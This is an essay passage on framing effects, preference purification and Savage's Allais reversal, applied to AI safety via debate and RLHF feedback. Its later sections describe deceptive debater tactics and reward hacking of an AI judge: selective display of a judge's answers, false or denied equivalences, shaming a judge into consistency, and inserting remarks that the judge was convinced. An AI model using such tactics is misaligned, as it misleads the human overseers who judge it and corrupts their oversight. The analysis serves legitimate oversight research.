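The philosopher Daniel Hausman, among those Infante and colleagues had criticised, replied that talk of purified preferences does not require an inner agent. He gives the example of a woman who cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for her and regrets each one. One can say that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational, without supposing that anyone inside her is doing the reasoning. In their answer to Hausman, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

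*The Econ within or the Econ above* develops this reply by distinguishing two kinds of rationality. Procedural rationality depends on how a person arrived at her attitudes, while structural rationality depends only on whether those attitudes fit together. On the structural view, her purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes fitted together, and no hidden process has to produce them. This removes the need for an inner agent, but it may not identify a single set of preferences, because attitudes can usually be made to fit together in more than one way. Hausman's example avoids this problem because the woman's knowledge, general aims and regret all count against the cake. A person who makes the Allais choices may have no such regret about either gamble.

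The criticism is more damaging to methods that correct people's answers without consulting them. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier survey answers conflict. They propose estimating how the patient weights probabilities and then replacing her weights with the stated probabilities, as expected utility theory requires. Infante and colleagues object that a person who gives extra weight to a 1% risk need not believe the risk is larger than 1%. The correction would be reasonable if the patient had misread the number, but she may have read it correctly and cared about the risk more than the theory allows.

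During reconciliation, by contrast, the person can refuse the correction. Bleichrodt and colleagues themselves recommend interviewing patients about inconsistent answers when they are able to talk. But an interviewer who assumes that a consistent preference must exist may keep asking until the patient produces one.

Infante and colleagues would let the doctor assume consistent preferences as a simplification. They compare this to a model of unemployment that assumes every job seeker has one home. Some real people may have two homes or none, so the economist has to assign them an address. The model may still be useful, but nobody would claim that the economist had discovered where those people lived.

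### When the wording is a reason

People may sometimes have good reason to answer differently in different frames. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006) that logically equivalent descriptions can give a listener different information. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, so that description gives a listener some evidence that it was full. Similarly, a patient whose doctor talks about the chance of survival may reasonably suspect that the doctor favours the treatment.

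On this view, people who answer two frames differently may be responding sensibly to a hint in the wording. The hint usually carries no information in an experiment, because the experimenter has assigned the wording at random, so a person who sees both versions is right to ignore it. But a doctor's choice of wording in a hospital may be informative. The answer a patient settles on after seeing both versions in a laboratory could therefore be a poor guide to what she should do when her own doctor picks one of them.

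José Luis Bermúdez goes further in *Frame It Again* (2020), arguing that a person can reasonably respond to two frames differently even when she knows they describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the goddess Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. For Bermúdez, each description brings out something that matters, so the conflict is not a mistake that Agamemnon could correct by noticing that the two are equivalent.

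A defender of reconciliation can agree that both considerations matter. Agamemnon still has only one decision to make, and his daughter's death counts against the sacrifice however he describes it. Seeing both descriptions together should help him weigh everything at once, which is a good reason to show people both frames. But people who see both may still not reach a stable verdict, and an experimenter who requires matching answers may be recording a decision to stop deliberating.

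Whether a person's choices conflict depends partly on who decides that two options are the same. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that decision theory has no "unproblematically given 'same things'". To a theorist, the cake at the front of the counter and the cake at the back are one option in two positions. A customer might think of them as two options, in which case her choices would not conflict. Few people would defend this view of the cake, but most of Frisch's students defended a similar distinction between buying and selling a bottle of old wine. Benjamin and colleagues left this judgement to participants by letting them reply that two situations differed.

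### What Savage's reversal achieved

Savage's change of mind in response to Allais is the best-documented case of someone resolving such a conflict, and he called the result the correction of an error. Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct how he got there in four stages:

1. Looking at the odds, he prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3.
2. He lays the gambles out as tickets. Assuming that one of tickets 1 to 11 wins, he finds that he would rather have Gamble 3 than Gamble 4. Assuming that one of the other tickets wins, he does not mind which he has.
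3. He reasons that he therefore prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 overall.
4. He now has two opposite preferences between Gambles 3 and 4, and the older one disappears.

Only the third stage is clearly reasoning. In the second, Savage consults his "purely personal taste", and the preference he finds there is as much a gut reaction as the ones he began with. The fourth stage is not reasoning either, because in Broome's theory reasoning can give a person a new attitude but cannot remove an old one. Savage described something similar. When he noticed a cycle in three of his own preferences and looked at them together, he found that at least one was no longer a preference.

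Broome doubts that people can reason their way to being rational merely by believing that rationality requires something of them. Savage arrived at preferences that satisfied his axiom without having to start from that belief, by reasoning about the gambles themselves with a rule that seemed right to him. Someone else could follow the same steps, so it makes sense for decision theorists to explain them and see who is persuaded.

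Dietrich and colleagues look for an error that almost anyone would recognise in Savage's first preference, for Gamble 4, and do not find one. Savage knew the prizes and the odds, made no arithmetic mistake and had no lapse of self-control. One might call it an oversight that he had not yet thought of the tickets, but this explains only why he had not formed the second preference sooner. It does not show that the first was mistaken.

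The two preferences came from different frames. A person who reads the odds compares an 89% chance of nothing with a 90% chance, and the difference seems trivial. A person who reads the table of tickets compares no chance of losing out with the 1% chance that ticket 1 is drawn, and the same difference seems important. Savage's car radio example is similar, since $93.85 seems small beside the price of a car and large by itself. He never explained why the second comparison is the right one. Someone could equally say that people fuss too much over small differences seen in isolation.

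Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage endorsed his new preference because he approved of the frame in which he had formed it. This was natural for him, because the frame was a table of the kind on which he had built his theory. His approval also explains why he could stand by Gamble 3 while still feeling drawn to Gamble 4. Other people may not approve of that frame. A person could agree with every step up to the third stage, notice that she now has two opposite preferences, and find that the new one disappears. Or she could settle on Gamble 3 and go back to Gamble 4 the next time she reads the odds.

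Savage's experience therefore does not justify anyone else in correcting people's choices. A policymaker who wants to steer people away from what they would themselves call errors has to know which choice is the error, and the axiom shows only that the choices are inconsistent. Savage could decide which of his own choices was wrong by consulting his taste, but a policymaker cannot do that for the public. Dietrich and colleagues allow that an adviser could take each person through Savage's steps and let her judge by her own standards. The adviser could then report what each person decided, but could not assume that the next client would decide the same way.

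This objection does not rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when they buy energy from one supplier while another sells the identical product for less. An outsider can identify that mistake by comparing the bills, without deciding which frame a household should trust.

### One conflict with two opposite solutions

Suppose Anna and Beth both make the Allais choices, Gambles 1 and 4. Both read Savage's table, accept the sure-thing principle and ask themselves his question, whether they would rather have $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of winning $2,500,000. Anna would rather have the $500,000, so she keeps Gamble 1 and changes from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Beth would rather have the chance at $2,500,000, so she keeps Gamble 4 and changes from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. They now disagree about both problems, even though they started with the same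 choices and accepted the same principle.

The algebra shows how little consistency settles. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $2,500,000 be 1 and the utility of $500,000 be u. Under expected utility theory, a person takes the safer gamble in both problems if

0.11u > 0.10, or u > 10/11 ≈ 0.909.

If u is below 0.909, she takes the riskier gamble in both choices. The theory requires her to use the same u each time but does not specify its value. Anna's u might be 0.95 and Beth's 0.85, and both women would be consistent.

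An adviser who saw only Anna's and Beth's first answers could not have told them apart. If he had assumed that everyone who makes the Allais choices really wants to play safe, he would have been right about Anna, but he would have given Beth the wrong gamble in both problems, including the one she had already answered as she wanted.

Savage's question separates Anna from Beth by adding a third choice to the two that already conflict. Infante and colleagues point out that this makes the set of inconsistent preferences larger. Savage used the third choice to settle the other two because he felt more confident about it. That is reasonable, but another person might feel most confident about their preference for Gamble 4 and use it to settle the rest.

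The same person might also reach either solution, depending on which problem she sees first. Someone who has just considered the certain $500,000 may stay cautious in the second problem, while someone who begins with the two long shots may keep favoring the bigger prize. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found signs of this with the disease problem, where people seemed to adjust their second answer to match their first.

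### What a stronger test would need

Experimenters therefore need more than greater consistency to show that people have moved closer to their reflective preferences. They also need evidence that the answers last and do not depend on how people reached them.

To test whether the reconciled answer is stable, the experimenter should ask again after people have had time to forget their answers, presenting the original frame alone and not mentioning any conflict. If a person who switched to Gamble 3 picks Gamble 4 again when she sees only the odds, she has not settled the matter the way Savage did. The Cornell visits were two to four weeks apart, which helps, but several months would be better. Even then, a person might repeat her answer out of habit or because she remembers a rule, or change it because her life has changed.

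A person's reflective preference should be the same whichever frame they see first. To test this, the experimenter should randomise which frame each person starts with and compare the two groups' reconciled answers. Suppose that 70% of those who began with lives saved end up choosing the sure programme, compared with 40% of those who began with lives lost. If the groups were alike to begin with, at least 30% of people would have ended with a different answer had they started from the other frame. Equal percentages would be encouraging, but the order could still have swayed some individuals in opposite directions. To find them, the experimenter would have to bring the same people back months later and start them from the other frame.

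Benjamin and colleagues included part of this test in their design. Some students saw the seven frames in order, others saw them in reverse, and the rest saw them in a random order, so one could compare the groups' final choices.

Participants should read an argument for each answer, in random order, before choosing again. Humphrey and Kruse's participants switched in both directions when they read only the argument against their own choices, so a one-sided explanation can make either answer look like people's reflective preference. The two arguments also need to be equally well made and easy to follow. Having several people write them and asking readers a few comprehension questions would help. Benjamin and colleagues doubt that experimenters have achieved this balance, because arguments for an axiom may pressure readers more or less than arguments against it, and nobody knows which.

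Answers that met all three conditions would be hard to dismiss as products of the procedure. If people's answers still depended on the starting frame, either they had not deliberated enough or they had no settled preference. The test could not distinguish between these explanations, but further rounds of deliberation might.

Knowing whether people act on their reconciled answers outside the laboratory would also help, but their behaviour there can be hard to interpret. Benjamin and colleagues describe interviews in which Zhang and Abaluck helped Americans on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, find the cheapest drug plan available to them. Few wanted to switch. Some had left the choice to a relative, and others were satisfied enough with their current plan and worried that a new one might be worse in some unforeseen way. An observer who saw only that they kept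 their plans might conclude that they had not understood the comparison.

Asking people later whether they are happy with their choice has a similar weakness. Infante and colleagues note that people judging their life satisfaction give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. A retired investor might therefore call her portfolio a success if she had just been asked about her own income, but a disappointment if she had just been asked about her neighbour's income.

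## Whether AI debate could use such confrontation

So far, experimenters have chosen which conflicts to show participants and written the explanations. In AI debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. One system could point out that the judge's answers conflict, and each could argue for a different way to resolve the conflict. But unlike most experimenters, both systems would be trying to win the debate.

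### How AI debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, for supervising AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. It is a game with five steps:

1. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them said the most useful true thing.
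5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training makes each system better at winning.

Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge can follow this exchange even if she would never have thought of the passport herself.

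The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a system that wants to win should tell the truth. Irving and colleagues explain the potential of debate by treating the judge as a function H, which gives 1 if she accepts an answer to question q and 0 if she does not. With only one system arguing, the system needs a statement x for which H(q, x) = 1. With two, Alice needs an x such that

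H(q, x, y) = 1 for every reply y that Bob could make.

In theory, if the debaters play perfectly and have enough rounds of replies, a judge who can check only short steps could settle a very large class of problems, including finding the best move in a length-limited game of Go.

If the judge is sensitive to framing, Bob can win a debate without refuting anything. Suppose y and y′ are two wordings of the same reply, and the judge accepts Alice's answer after y but rejects it after y′. Bob can then win by choosing y′.

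### Why questions of value are harder

Nobody has a list of correct answers to questions of value. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested defining the right answer as the one a person would give if she had learned of her biases, had all the knowledge in the world and could think for as long as she liked. That answer is close to her reflective preference. They acknowledged that it may not be well defined for real people, and cited Sugden's objection to the idea that each person has a rational agent inside a psychological shell.

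In practice, the standard has to be the judge's own considered verdict. But the debate produces that verdict, so an experimenter cannot use the verdict to check whether the debate led the judge to the right answer. Irving and Askell therefore recommended starting with questions whose answers the experimenter knows and the judge does not.

Irving and colleagues noted that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions. They wondered whether arguments could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. To test this, they suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are prone to bias and seeing how the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

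Irving and Askell asked a similar question about gambles, but worried that an expected utility calculation might prove the answer too quickly for the other side to argue back. The Allais choices would avoid this problem, because a debater could still dispute the independence axiom, as Allais did.

Debate also tends to follow a single line of argument, while a question of value may require weighing several considerations at once. One debater could summarise all of them and let the other challenge any part of the summary. Irving and colleagues thought this would work if the considerations could be combined by a simple rule such as addition, but were unsure about other cases.

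An experimenter can sometimes tell that a judgment has gone wrong without knowing the right answer. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 CVs, some under white-sounding names and others under African American-sounding ones. The name affected the chance of a reply. We don't know which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name should not have mattered. Frame conflicts offer the same standard, which is only partial because an employer could meet it by rejecting everyone.

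### Errors that do not average out

Irving and Askell thought debate might amplify whatever the judge brings to it. A judge who adjusts once she learns of a bias could reach better verdicts than she would alone, while a judge who enjoys hearing her bias confirmed could reach worse ones. They suspected debate might work only if the judge's ability is above some threshold, but did not know whether people are above it.

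Hilton and Irving (2025), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, returned to this weakness in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Asking more judges helps if their errors are random, but if they all tend to make the same error, a debate protocol has to reach the answer through different questions. Framing effects, if they are errors at all, are errors that judges tend to share. Asking another thousand people about lives saved would only measure the preference for the sure programme more precisely.

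Hilton and Irving consider a judge who is wrong on at most a small share, ε, of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Their protocol lets Bob overwrite up to that share of the judge's answers. Alice can then win only with an argument that still holds when those answers are wrong.

ε depends on which questions one counts. If people err on 1% of the questions they normally meet, debaters who learned where those errors lie could steer every debate towards them, and the judge would then be wrong nearly every time. A reader of the post also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply suggested paying for better answers to some questions, with larger teams and more time.

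Frame conflicts could help a little with this, because they give a lower bound on the error rate. If a share d of judges answer two equivalent questions differently, each of those judges has given at least one wrong answer, so at least d/2 of all the answers are wrong. In the disease problem, where at least 50% of people would give conflicting answers, the lower bound is 25%. This assumes that the two questions are equivalent and that each judge has a single right answer, which critics of preference purification would dispute.

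### Recent debates with human judges

Debate seems to help human judges when the question has a known answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar area of science or technology, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (the correct answer) or only funded research into them. They then read a debate between two copies of an AI model and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI system argued for one answer and the judge could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

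The rise partly reflects a low starting point, since judges who guessed after the debate would also have gone from 41% to about 50%. In another experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges went from 52% to 63% after reading a debate and before discussing it in a group. The 63% is harder to explain by guessing, but the rise was not statistically reliable once they corrected for the number of tests they ran.

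In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also found that debate beat a single adviser, this time on factual claims about COVID-19. The improvement was largest, at 15.2%, among people who held mainstream beliefs.

Style can move judges too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias: repeating an early claim to anchor the judge, arguing at greater length, or using jargon or fallacies. Together, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with an uncertainty range of about 3 to 14 points, but no single style had a reliable effect.

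That figure does not describe an ordinary debate, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. They also left the opponent's statements unchanged from the original debate, so the opponent never had a chance to point out the trick. The experiment shows that judges are vulnerable to such tricks, but not how much an alert opponent could protect them.

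Some evidence about the effect of having an opponent comes from AI judges. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) found that a system trained without an opponent learned to exploit the judge, for instance by inserting remarks that the judge was convinced. Debate training reduced this cheating. With a weaker judge, an extra turn of rebuttal brought accuracy nearly back to the level the stronger judge had reached without it. But rebuttals in this experiment could point to mistakes in the work, which may not be possible when the dispute is about values.

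Experimenters have mostly avoided such questions. Carro and colleagues explain that changing a judge's mind in a debate about a subjective question does not show that her judgement has improved. The one exception they mention is their own earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025). It used subjective questions to study how the debaters' prior beliefs affected their persuasiveness, and did not test whether judges ended up closer to what they wanted.

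### How wording affects the feedback that trains AI

Developers already train AI systems on people's answers to questions of value. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a system's responses, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the system learns to produce responses that the second model rates highly. If people's judgments depend on wording, the system learns this dependence too.

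Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI system from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of requests that they judged to be the same request in different words. In 281 cases, one person had rated both requests in a pair. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these cases and by no more than 15 points in 70.8%. One person gave 100 to a request for a way to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

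These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and some of those decisions are doubtful. One pair consists of two harmless but different questions: which degrees are most common among senior executives at Goldman Sachs, and where its chief executive went to college. Another pair consists of requests for ways to find weaknesses in an app, but only one includes a statement that nobody will exploit them.

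People also give different ratings to the same item. In a second dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found someone who rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Some of the gaps in PluriHarms must be this kind of noise. For the pair about the app, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, yet the average ratings were almost identical (48.2 and 49.3). The reactor requests are better evidence of a wording effect because their averages differed more (79.6 and 64.7).

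A small survey adds weak evidence in the same direction. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded requests, and ratings shifted by a statistically significant amount for one pair. Ghafouri and colleagues say they did not design the survey as a controlled experiment. They report an average shift of 17.7 points across the two pairs, yet only about 13% of participants (two people) changed any rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, so neither deserves much weight.

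One remedy is to discard the ratings of people who contradict themselves. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped in 18.6% of cases. However, a person who rates everything at 100 is perfectly consistent, and the more consistent raters did give ratings about 13 points higher on average. Asking people which of their conflicting ratings they stand by would at least keep the inconsistent raters' views in the data.

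### An illustrative protocol

The protocol below illustrates how debate could do this. None of the debate experiments discussed here tried anything like it, and no result shows that it would work.

Suppose a health agency wants an AI adviser to choose between the two programmes in the disease problem as the public would want.

1. The computer picks a starting frame at random, either lives saved or lives lost. The judge answers in that frame, answers some unrelated questions, and then answers in the other frame.
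2. If her two answers conflict, Alice shows them side by side and explains that saving exactly 200 of 600 people means that exactly 400 die. Bob may dispute that the two versions are equivalent.
3. Alice argues for taking the sure programme in both frames, and Bob for taking the gamble in both. The computer assigns these sides before the judge answers, and it picks who speaks first at random. Each side gets a reply.
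4. The judge may change either answer, reject the equivalence, or accept the equivalence and keep both answers anyway. She gives a reason.

| Judge's response | What the AI adviser would learn | Result of the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the sure programme in both frames | She wants the sure programme, however it is worded | Alice wins |
| Takes the gamble in both frames | She wants the gamble, however it is worded | Bob wins |
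| Rejects the equivalence | Her answer depends on the difference she names | Draw |
| Keeps both answers but accepts the equivalence | She has no settled answer | Draw |

Fixing the sides in advance should make it harder to mislead the judge. Irving and colleagues tested this in a simulated debate about images of handwritten digits, in which two players took turns revealing pixels to a judge program. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name a digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could adapt as the game went on.

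The experimenter would mix in placebo conflicts as well as placebo reconsiderations. In a placebo conflict, the two questions look like two frames of one problem but differ in a fact that matters. For example, 200 of the 600 people might be saved in one version, while 300 die in the other. The experimenter would instruct a debater to claim that the two are equivalent. Suppose 60% of judges made their answers match after a real conflict and 40% did so after a placebo conflict. Most of the matching after real conflicts might then have little to do with whether the questions were really equivalent.

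Recording the judge's view after each statement would also help. Irving and colleagues suggest this as a test of whether a debate has settled anything, since a judge who changes sides with every new statement would probably change again if the debate went on. Asking her again later, in only one frame, could test whether her answer lasts.

### What the protocol might add

Bob would need the same answer in both frames to win, so he could no longer win just by finding a wording that suits him. The judge would also hear a case for each side, which matters because one-sided arguments have moved people in both directions.

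A debater could also respond to what a particular judge had misunderstood, which a fixed text cannot do. This might help people who leave violations of the more complex axioms in place because they have not seen the conflict. It would work only if the judge could speak during the debate. Irving and Askell ran an informal debate about computer science in which the judge misread the question and picked the lying debater, and the honest debater never discovered the misunderstanding. They let the judge ask questions in the next debate.

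The draws could be useful too. An adviser trained only on wins and losses would learn a firm answer to every question, even where people have none. Irving and Askell would count an AI system as aligned if it recognised this uncertainty and chose an action that was reasonable either way, or waited for people to deliberate further.

### How debaters could exploit it

Debaters could mislead a judge by choosing which of her conflicting answers to show her. Suppose she has answered a question in five wordings, and favoured the sure programme in four of them and the gamble in one. Bob could show her the odd answer beside just one of the other four, as if she were evenly torn. Alice could reply by showing the remaining three, but she might run out of turns, and four matching answers would be weak evidence of the judge's preference if all four wordings encouraged caution. The debaters might also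 overlook the same conflict if they were copies of one model. Nobody has measured how often an opponent would notice a misleading selection, or whether pointing it out would correct the judge's impression.

A debater could also present a false equivalence. Alice might tell a judge who has made the Allais choices that the two problems are the same choice in different words. Bob only needs to point out that this assumes the sure-thing principle, and could then give Allais's argument for valuing certainty.

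The judge may not follow him, however. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people are more likely to defer inappropriately to an AI system if they believe it knows more than they do. Training could make this worse. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. A debater trained to win might therefore learn to offer the false equivalences that judges accept. Placebo conflicts would catch some of these, but only the kinds the experimenter had thought to include.

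The opposite trick is to deny a true equivalence. Suppose Bob expects to win 30% of debates on the merits and lose 70%. If a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, his average score is

0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4,

so he does better by persuading the judge that the two versions differ. Almost any change of wording offers some difference to talk about. Alice could ask him which fact differs, and the judge could give him the loss if he could not name one. But this rule would also penalise a debater who made the honest point that the wording itself can matter, as Bermúdez argues it does for Agamemnon. Irving and colleagues met a similar difficulty with debaters who admit ignorance. A judge should reward the admission when it is justified, but debate becomes useless if arguing that nobody can know always wins.

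Finally, debaters could exploit the judge's wish to look consistent. Alice might remark that a sensible person would not give two answers to one question, and the judge might change the gamble to the sure programme out of embarrassment. Bob could reply that the judge is free to keep both answers, but he has a reason to say this only if he expects to lose. If he thinks embarrassment will push the judge towards the gamble, he will keep quiet. When the two sides are evenly matched, neither gains on average by defending the judge's right to keep both answers. The experimenter could state that right on a neutral screen or add a third debater who wins if the judge keeps both, though a third debater might talk judges out of corrections they would have been glad to make.

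A first trial could include conflicts that do have a right answer, such as Tversky and Kahneman's pair of decisions in which the popular choices leave people $10 worse off whatever happens. The trial would test whether the better choices win when one debater is free to use all these tricks and the other is free to expose them. If they lost, the protocol would be unlikely to work on the disease problem. If they won, the result might still not carry over to that problem, because the honest debater might have won by showing the arithmetic, and arithmetic can't settle how to weigh certain lives against a chance of saving more.
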